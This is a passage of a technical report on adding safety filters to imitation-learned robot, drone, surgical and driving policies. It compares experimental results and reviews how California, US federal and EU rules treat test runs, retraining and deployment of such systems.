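*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss in experiments with a real robot arm. The experiments used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket in one task and close a drawer in the other. In every test, an obstacle blocked the shortest path.

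All versions of the policies learned from 200 demonstrations per task, without a filter or learner roll-outs. In the standard version, the demonstrator always took the direct path, which the obstacles did not block. In the other two versions, 150 of the demonstrations were more varied. The demonstrator either took curved and sideways paths with no obstacle in the way, or went above, to the left and to the right of an obstacle that blocked the direct path. The filter used a control barrier function to keep the gripper away from the obstacle. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision.

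| Policy and task | Direct paths, no filter | Direct paths, filter | Varied paths, filter | Practised avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies trained on direct paths collided in every run. Adding the filter at deployment prevented every collision, but it also reduced how often π0.5 completed the tasks. If we ignore collisions, π0.5 completed the two tasks in 30% and 45% of runs without the filter, but it completed each task only once in 20 runs with it. GR00T's success rate fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task.

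The filter and the obstacles were the same in the last three columns, so the failures can't all be due to a filter that left no way through. Broader demonstrations let the policy finish the task after a correction. Variety appeared to matter more than quantity. With a fixed number of demonstrations, success rose as the person showed one, two and then three ways around the obstacle. With only 50 varied demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task safely in 50% to 60% of runs.

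The varied demonstrations may also have made corrections less necessary. Huang and colleagues ran two of the retrained π0.5 policies on the sponge task without the filter. With familiar obstacles, the policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and the one trained on practised avoidance did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. The improvement in the table therefore probably reflects both better recovery and fewer interventions, but the experiment does not separate the two. The remaining collisions do show that better demonstrations could not replace the filter.

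Huang and colleagues support their method with a short proof about coverage, which measures the distance between two distributions of states on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose the direct demonstrations are 1.6 from the states that the filtered policy visits, and the varied demonstrations are 1.0 from them. If three quarters of the data are varied, the mixture's distance from those states is at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.15.

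However, the proof treats the states the filtered policy visits as fixed. Retraining changes those states, which is why DAgger works in rounds. Huang and colleagues did not test a policy trained on filtered roll-outs, so their results do not show whether that would have worked better than using varied demonstrations.

*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) also argues that the quality of the underlying policy limits how well a filtered system can perform. Like SAFE-GIL, its method pushes the expert towards dangerous states during demonstrations, and engineers can combine it with a filter at deployment.

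### Demonstrating with the filter on

If the filter stays on during the demonstrations, the expert can also directly visit the states it leads to. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) tried this in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* with 20 people who steered a simulated spacecraft past obstacles. A safety controller blocked commands that opposed its own and took over when the craft came too close to an obstacle. It had no information about where the person wanted to go.

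With the controller's help, 96.0% of the demonstrations were safe and successful, compared with 38.5% without it. In the hardest environment, participants who started without help produced no successful unassisted demonstrations. Broad and colleagues then trained a network on the assisted demonstrations by behaviour cloning and ran it with the same controller, so that it would encounter roughly the same states as in its training data.

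In the examples shown, the network avoided all obstacles with the controller on but failed to do so in the hardest environment with it off. The paper includes pictures of successful runs but no success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The network also never ran with a controller that was absent from its training data, so the experiments did not test adding a filter only at deployment.

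The assisted demonstrations were more cautious. In the simplest environment, they took 27 seconds on average instead of 15.5 and ended at about a third of the speed. A policy trained on them will copy some of this caution, even where the filter would have allowed faster movement.

### Braking without leaving the path

A filter can avoid much of the shift if it only slows the machine down. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes such a filter for robot arms that work next to people. The policy outputs a sequence of movements, and a planner turns them into a smooth path. The filter then checks a short stretch of this path followed by a complete stop. If the space the arm would sweep does not overlap with the space the person could reach in that time, the arm continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check, along the same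 path. For tasks that involve touching a person, the filter instead limits the energy of an impact.

The arm may be late, but it does not move to an unfamiliar position. Römer and colleagues also gave the policy only camera images and the arm's joint angles, not its speed, so that a slow or stationary arm would not in itself be an unfamiliar observation.

In one task, a robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same workspace. The policy succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with the braking filter, but in only 43% with a control barrier function, which often pushed the arm sideways into positions from which the policy had trouble recovering. Across all the physical tests, which also included feeding and taking blocks from a hand, the success rate was 79% without a filter and 80% with the braking filter. Every run without the filter violated a safety constraint.

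The contrast was even greater in three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle. The average success rate was 69% to 72% with the braking filter, 70% with the same path planner but no braking, and 4% with the control barrier function.

This approach works only if the obstacle moves away, as a person's hand eventually will. An arm that can only brake will wait indefinitely in front of a fixed obstacle, such as a box on the table. Huang and colleagues, whose obstacles never moved, say they let their filter leave the path to avoid such a wait. Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work.

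When the filter brakes, it also changes the situation more for a car than for a robot arm, because the surrounding traffic keeps moving while the car slows down. The car can then be in a situation that is new to the policy, even if it hasn't left its lane.

### The case for adding the filter late

The main advantage of adding the filter only at deployment is modularity. Cao and Borrelli note that engineers can combine a filter with any policy without retraining the policy. Engineers can also replace the filter when they get a better model of the machine, or add a constraint that nobody had thought of during training. If a policy has adapted to one filter, a new filter that corrects it differently could create the same kind of shift.

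Adding the filter late also saves computation. Geiger and Straehle's filter needed about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor to compute one set of safe actions, and training requires many such sets. In the simulated drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, each training step took about five times as long with the filter. In a more detailed simulator, which was already slow, each step took only about 14% longer. Their filter also reduced the number of steps needed to reach a good score by a factor of 2.5. Training with the filter could therefore well be faster on a physical machine, where each step takes real time.

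Adding a safety filter only at deployment does not always reduce performance. In *RAIL*, Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024) built a predictive filter that switches to a backup plan when the policy's own plan fails its safety check, and tested it on policies trained entirely from recordings.

In two simulated mazes, the policy always reached the goal without the filter but broke a safety constraint in 85% of runs. Jung and colleagues caused these violations deliberately by training the policy on recordings that included collisions with the walls and adding the safety constraints only after training. With the filter, the policy reached the goal without a violation in 97% and 95% of runs. The backup planner alone did so in only 58% and 49%, because it could not plan far enough ahead. The late filter probably worked so well because the recordings covered much of the maze, so its corrections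 seldom led the policy to places they didn't cover.

Jung and colleagues tested two kinds of policy in a simulated task where an arm had to pick up a can among other objects, and the results were mixed. One was a diffusion policy, which produces a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The other was ACT, which uses a transformer network to predict a block of actions.

| Policy | Success, including unsafe runs | Safe success without filter | Safe success with filter |
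|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

Without the filter, the diffusion policy completed the task unsafely in 20% of its runs, often by pushing other objects aside. The filter turned about half of these runs into safe successes. ACT completed the task unsafely in 12% of its runs. With the filter, it lost all of these successes, and its safe success rate also fell by 4 points. Across 32 policies with different settings, the filter's effect on the safe success rate ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 16.

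The filter tended to hurt the best policies most, because some of their success had depended on breaking the constraints. It sometimes helped weaker policies, possibly by making them move more carefully in tight spaces. The diffusion policy needed nearly twice as many steps with the filter, because it kept generating unsafe plans before one passed the check.

Jung and colleagues' filter requires the exact positions of all objects and a prediction of what the policy will observe next. This prediction is much harder to make when the policy uses camera images, so the filter would be difficult to add to many existing driving policies, even without retraining.

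### What reinforcement learning experiments add

Reinforcement learning provides more direct comparisons between filtering in one phase and filtering in both, but the learner gets different feedback. A reinforcement learner earns less reward when a correction slows the machine down, so it can learn to avoid the correction, whereas a DAgger learner receives only the expert's labels.

In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulated drone task, a policy trained without a filter or a penalty scored 222 out of 250 when run without the filter. Its score fell to 200 when the team added the filter, while a policy trained with the filter scored 214. On a real drone with the filter on, the policy trained without it scored 264 out of 375, and the policy trained with it scored 316. The policy trained without the filter also changed its commands much more abruptly in simulation, a sign of chattering.

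Much of this loss disappeared when the team penalised violations during training, without a filter. With the filter added at deployment, the best policy trained this way scored 210 in simulation, only 4 points below the policy trained with the filter. The gap on the real drone was also about 4 points. But even with the penalty, the simulated drone violated a constraint in 67% of training steps. The method is therefore a simple way to prepare a policy in a simulator for a filter added later, but it is unsuitable for training on a machine that can do damage.

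*Turning Safety into Competence* found a larger difference in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to cross the opponent's line and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policy that trained with the filter and kept it at deployment won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Four other methods trained without the filter won between 37% and 56%. Adding the same filter at deployment raised the share of games they played without violations to between 84% and 92%, but they still won only between 41% and 54%.

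In a second version of the game, one robot attacked and the other defended. The best of the other methods won 68% of its games without the filter but only 46% with it, and its play became no safer. According to the paper, these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter intervened too often for them to play well. The filter did not prevent every violation because it was itself a trained network.

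Training with the filter should also help a DAgger learner, although these experiments do not test this. If the filter is on during the roll-outs, the expert labels the states that the filter's corrections lead to, and so shows the learner how to leave the side strip. But rare corrections produce few of these labels. In the four-state example, the filter acts in about one run in 40, so a round of 50 roll-outs would contain 1.25 visits to the side strip on average, and more than a quarter of rounds would contain none. Engineers who know where the corrections lead can start some runs in those states and let the expert demonstrate how to continue.

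## What do driving, medicine and aviation require of test runs and of deployed systems?

When a company runs a learner on a public road to collect corrections, the law generally treats the run as a test drive. Regulators in driving, medicine and aviation all distinguish testing from normal use, but most of their rules suit a system that stays the same throughout a test. A DAgger learner changes after every round, so a permit may cover the first version more clearly than later ones.

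### California's three permits

Driving projects commonly start in simulation, move to a closed track and only then go onto public roads with a safety driver. Goff and colleagues kept their training rounds in a simulator, while Kelly and colleagues used a real car and simulated obstacles. California law requires a similar sequence. Under the testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, a manufacturer must first test its vehicles in controlled conditions as close as practicable to the intended *operational design domain* (the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather).

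California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment. The DMV announced the current regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They opened all three permits to vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which the state had previously excluded.

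| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road testing needed first, ordinary vehicles | None | 50,000 miles with a driver | A further 50,000 miles without one |
| Road testing needed first, heavy vehicles | None | 500,000 miles with a driver | A further 500,000 miles without one |
| Who can step in | A test driver in the driver's seat | Remote staff | Remote staff |
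| Paying passengers | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed, subject to other permits |

To run robotaxis, companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules did not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

The testing rules apply to any vehicle designed to drive without constant human monitoring, even if it cannot do so yet. They therefore cover a first-round learner with a safety driver, but not a driver-assistance product that always needs a human supervisor, such as openpilot.

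A test driver must be able to take over immediately. The driver needs three years with a valid licence, at most one penalty point, no at-fault accident that injured anyone, and ten years without a conviction for drink or drug driving. Training must include practice in recovering from hazardous situations and must match the driver's experience to the system's technical maturity. This matching requirement is the closest the rules come to requiring more protection in the early rounds.

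For driverless testing, a manufacturer must explain how the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop when it cannot continue. Remote staff must also be able to stop the vehicle, and the manufacturer must state the average and maximum communication delay between them and the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a delay of half a second adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. A remote supervisor is therefore a poor substitute for a test driver if the learner still makes sudden mistakes.

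Deployed vehicles need more built-in protection than test vehicles. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside the operational design domain. If that domain excludes rain, a test driver can take over when rain starts, but a deployed vehicle has to recognise the rain and respond by itself. Manufacturers must also certify that, based on their own tests, they are satisfied the vehicles are safe for public roads.

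### Which takeovers must a company report?

The permits depend partly on a company's test record, which includes every takeover by a test driver in response to a system failure. Manufacturers must report these takeovers to the DMV each month, even when a simulation predicts that the car would have been fine without the driver.

A failure is defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, including when its performance is degraded. If the learner drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, that probably counts as a failure. It is less clear whether a company must report a takeover when the driver steps in early just to demonstrate a smoother line through a bend. A project that uses HG-DAgger could produce many such corrections, so its monthly totals would be hard to compare with those of a company that only tests its system.

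Companies must also report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The threshold is a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more. For example, a company must report the event if a safety filter inside the system brakes at 8 m/s² behind a stationary lorry. Braking by the test driver does not count as a braking event, although it may count as a takeover. The braking reports could therefore show how often a filter brakes hard.

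### Retraining between drives

A permit application must state each test vehicle's software version. For driverless testing, the manufacturer must apply again before it changes the type of road, the area, the hours of operation or the vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Retraining the policy is not on this list. The corresponding list for testing with a driver is open-ended, so the DMV could perhaps treat a new software version as a change to the permit, though the text leaves this unclear.

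The mileage requirement has the same gap, because it lets several versions of the software share the 50,000 miles. Suppose a company retrains its policy after every 5,000 miles and has no crash in ten rounds. If one policy had driven the whole distance, the 3/n formula would rule out crash rates above about one in 17,000 miles. But the tenth policy has driven only 5,000 miles, which rules out only rates above about one in 1,700 miles. If the company retrains once more at the end, the newest policy has no test miles of its own.

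Besides mileage, the DMV considers a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Each application must include one, and the department may consult outside experts about it. A company could explain there how it checks each retrained policy before the next drive. The rules call for evidence of "artificial intelligence safety" but do not require such a check.

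Retraining a deployed system is also not on the list of changes that need an amended permit. Instead, the California DMV makes the manufacturer responsible for validating updates. Privately owned vehicles may not drive autonomously until they have received the available updates that improve safety or keep the vehicle within the law. This requirement could spread a bad update as quickly as a good one, so safety depends heavily on the manufacturer's validation.

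A manufacturer that tests on public roads must show that it can pay court judgments of up to $5 million for injuries, deaths and property damage. This requirement guarantees some money for victims but doesn't determine who was at fault. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law, which places some of the responsibility on the company that trained the policy.

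### Surgery on a pig's gallbladder

Surgical robots can make many of their early mistakes on tissue from dead animals. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of a gallbladder, which is part of gallbladder removal. The robot learned from demonstrations on pig organs outside the body.

The system has two policies. The upper one takes camera images and outputs a short instruction in ordinary language, either the next step of the task or a correction such as moving an arm to one side. The lower one turns the instruction into movements of the instruments. The robot also learned from people's spoken corrections. This resembles DAgger with a sentence as the label, since the person says what to do while the lower policy keeps control of the instruments.

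The finished system completed the procedure on all eight test gallbladders without human help. Eight successes rule out only failure rates above about 31%. The organs also did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing, so a similar result would be considerably harder to achieve in a living patient.

A spoken correction is a weak safety measure for a patient, because a surgeon who sees the scissors closing on the wrong duct has no time to say so and wait for two networks to respond. On a pig's organ, the worst outcome is a spoiled specimen, so the team can let the learner continue long enough to see whether it recovers. In a trial on patients, the surgeon would need a way to stop the instruments directly.

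### From a clinical study to an approved device

In the United States, such a trial would come under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for investigational devices. A study of a device that poses a significant risk needs approval from the agency and an ethics board, and patients must give informed consent.

These rules cover devices that change during a study. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, normally needs approval before it changes the device or the study plan. It can instead make the change and notify the agency within five working days if the change responds to information from the study and does not significantly alter the design or the basic principles of operation.

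A retrained network might qualify, since its architecture and task stay the same. But a small change in the weights can alter what the robot does near an artery, so a cautious sponsor would ask for approval first. A sponsor who retrained the network after every patient would have to make this judgement each time, unless the agency had approved the retraining procedure in the original plan.

Marketing authorisation applies to a device that the manufacturer has finished testing. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to avoid some of these submissions with a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency's guidance on such plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

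- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For example, the maker of a surgical camera system could plan to retrain its network on images from new hospitals and release the retrained network only if accuracy on a fixed set of test images does not fall. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that meet the plan's conditions without another submission.

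A plan of this kind covers a series of versions, each of which must pass testing before it reaches patients. It does not authorise a manufacturer to look for a half-trained policy's mistakes by running it on patients, which would still require a clinical study.

US rules are less definite about who pays if a study injures someone. A consent form may not waive patients' right to sue for negligence. If the study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must tell patients whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but federal rules generally do not require the sponsor to provide either.

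### Learning treatments from records

When a policy recommends the wrong drug dose, the harm may appear hours or days later, so a doctor who watches the learner cannot wait for a visible error before taking over. Researchers therefore generally train such policies on patient records.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician* (Komorowski et al., 2018) used records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions to train a policy for when to give fluids and blood-pressure drugs to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study used reinforcement learning rather than imitation, and tested the policy on records from other hospitals. No patient received a treatment because the policy had recommended it.

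This removes the danger of roll-outs but also the information they would provide. If doctors never gave a certain dose to patients in a certain condition, the records do not show what would have happened. Hospitals can also run a policy silently, without showing doctors its recommendations. As with the handheld devices in the SteerUMI experiments, this reveals only the policy's first disagreement with the expert.

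### Drones among trees

In one of the first physical tests of DAgger, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2013) trained a small four-rotor drone to avoid trees using a single cheap camera (*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*). The learner flew the drone, and a human pilot supplied the labels.

The drone hit trees, and many failures came from the camera's narrow field of view, because a tree could leave the image while it was still close enough to hit. DAgger could train the policy to react better to what was in the image, but a policy that uses only the current image cannot avoid a tree outside it.

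The main protection was that a crash did little damage, because the drone flew at no more than 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, a half-kilogram drone has a kinetic energy of about 0.6 joules, roughly that of an apple dropped from knee height. Its rotors can still cut someone, so people have to keep their distance.

Faster flight makes this approach much less attractive. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained a drone to fly through forests at about 10 metres per second. A crash at that speed has 44 times as much energy as one at the slower speed, for a drone of the same weight. They ran DAgger entirely in simulation, with an expert that knew the exact position of every obstacle, and then flew the finished policy among real trees.

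### Flight rules for learners and finished systems

The US rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, have no separate provisions for learners. They make one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for each flight. The pilot must ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to people or property if control is lost "for any reason".

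This last requirement suits roll-outs because it does not depend on how good the policy is. A team can satisfy it with a net, an empty field or a very light drone. It applies to the first trained policy as it does to the final one, and retraining between flights needs no new approval. The pilot is also responsible for flights in which a network chooses every command, so the person who answers for a crash may not be the person who trained the network.

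For larger aircraft, the rules for testing and deployment differ more. A developer can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate, but test flights have to take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The agency has to approve an aircraft's design before it can enter ordinary commercial service. It also has to approve later design changes, with a simpler procedure for minor ones.

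A network that keeps learning in service does not fit easily into aircraft certification. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Engineers can test learned AI and approve it as one version of the design, but learning AI may differ in flight from the version they tested. DAgger can produce a learned policy if its training rounds end before certification, but the policy counts as learning AI while the rounds continue.

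### The European Union's rules for real-world tests

The EU's AI Act, which applies across sectors, exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full clause, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), excludes tests in real-world conditions from this exemption. A team can therefore run DAgger in a simulator without meeting the Act's testing conditions, but may have to meet them once the learner operates among the public.

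The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed both the testing rules and the timetable. Under the European Union's *Article 60*, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions must meet these requirements, among others:

- A national authority approves the test plan. In most cases, 30 days without an answer count as approval.
- The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
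- The people taking part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.
- Qualified staff oversee the test.
- The system's decisions can be reversed and disregarded.

The last condition suits software that ranks job applications, because an employer can ignore the ranking, but it is hard to apply to a robot that could cut an artery. Article 60 covers medical devices among other products, and the separate law on testing those devices still applies.

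Cars and aircraft belong to a different group, Section B of the Act's first annex. The amendment also moved machinery there (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), which affects many robot arms. For this group, *Article 60a* lets each EU member state decide whether to allow real-world tests under the Act. It keeps the requirements for consent and oversight but drops the requirement that decisions be reversible, which is sensible for cars because a swerve can't be undone.

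The consent rule is harder to apply. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who participate in it. A passenger clearly participates, but it is doubtful whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car does. Counting pedestrians as subjects would make a test on an ordinary street nearly impossible, but if they are excluded, the rule would not protect some of the people the learner is most likely to injure.

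Neither article states whether a retrained policy needs new approval. The company could describe the training rounds and the checks between them in its test plan, and ask the authority to approve the whole procedure. A training run also may not count as a test, because the Act defines real-world testing as a way to gather reliable data and to verify that a system conforms to the law, while a DAgger round gathers data to change the system.

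Once a high-risk system is on the market, its provider has continuing duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. The testing rules appear to have kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. For cars, aircraft and machinery, most of the continuing duties have to come through each sector's own laws.

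The Act also allows for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This rule resembles the American change control plan and has the same limit, because a provider can hardly specify in advance what a policy will learn from mistakes that nobody has seen yet.

EU law is clearer about harm during tests than the American rules for clinical studies. It makes the provider liable, under the applicable liability rules, for any damage caused during its real-world testing, and Article 60a applies the same provision to cars, aircraft and machinery. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. For a DAgger project, retraining on the incident might be part of the remedy, but the provider would need evidence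 that the new policy is safer before putting it back on the road.
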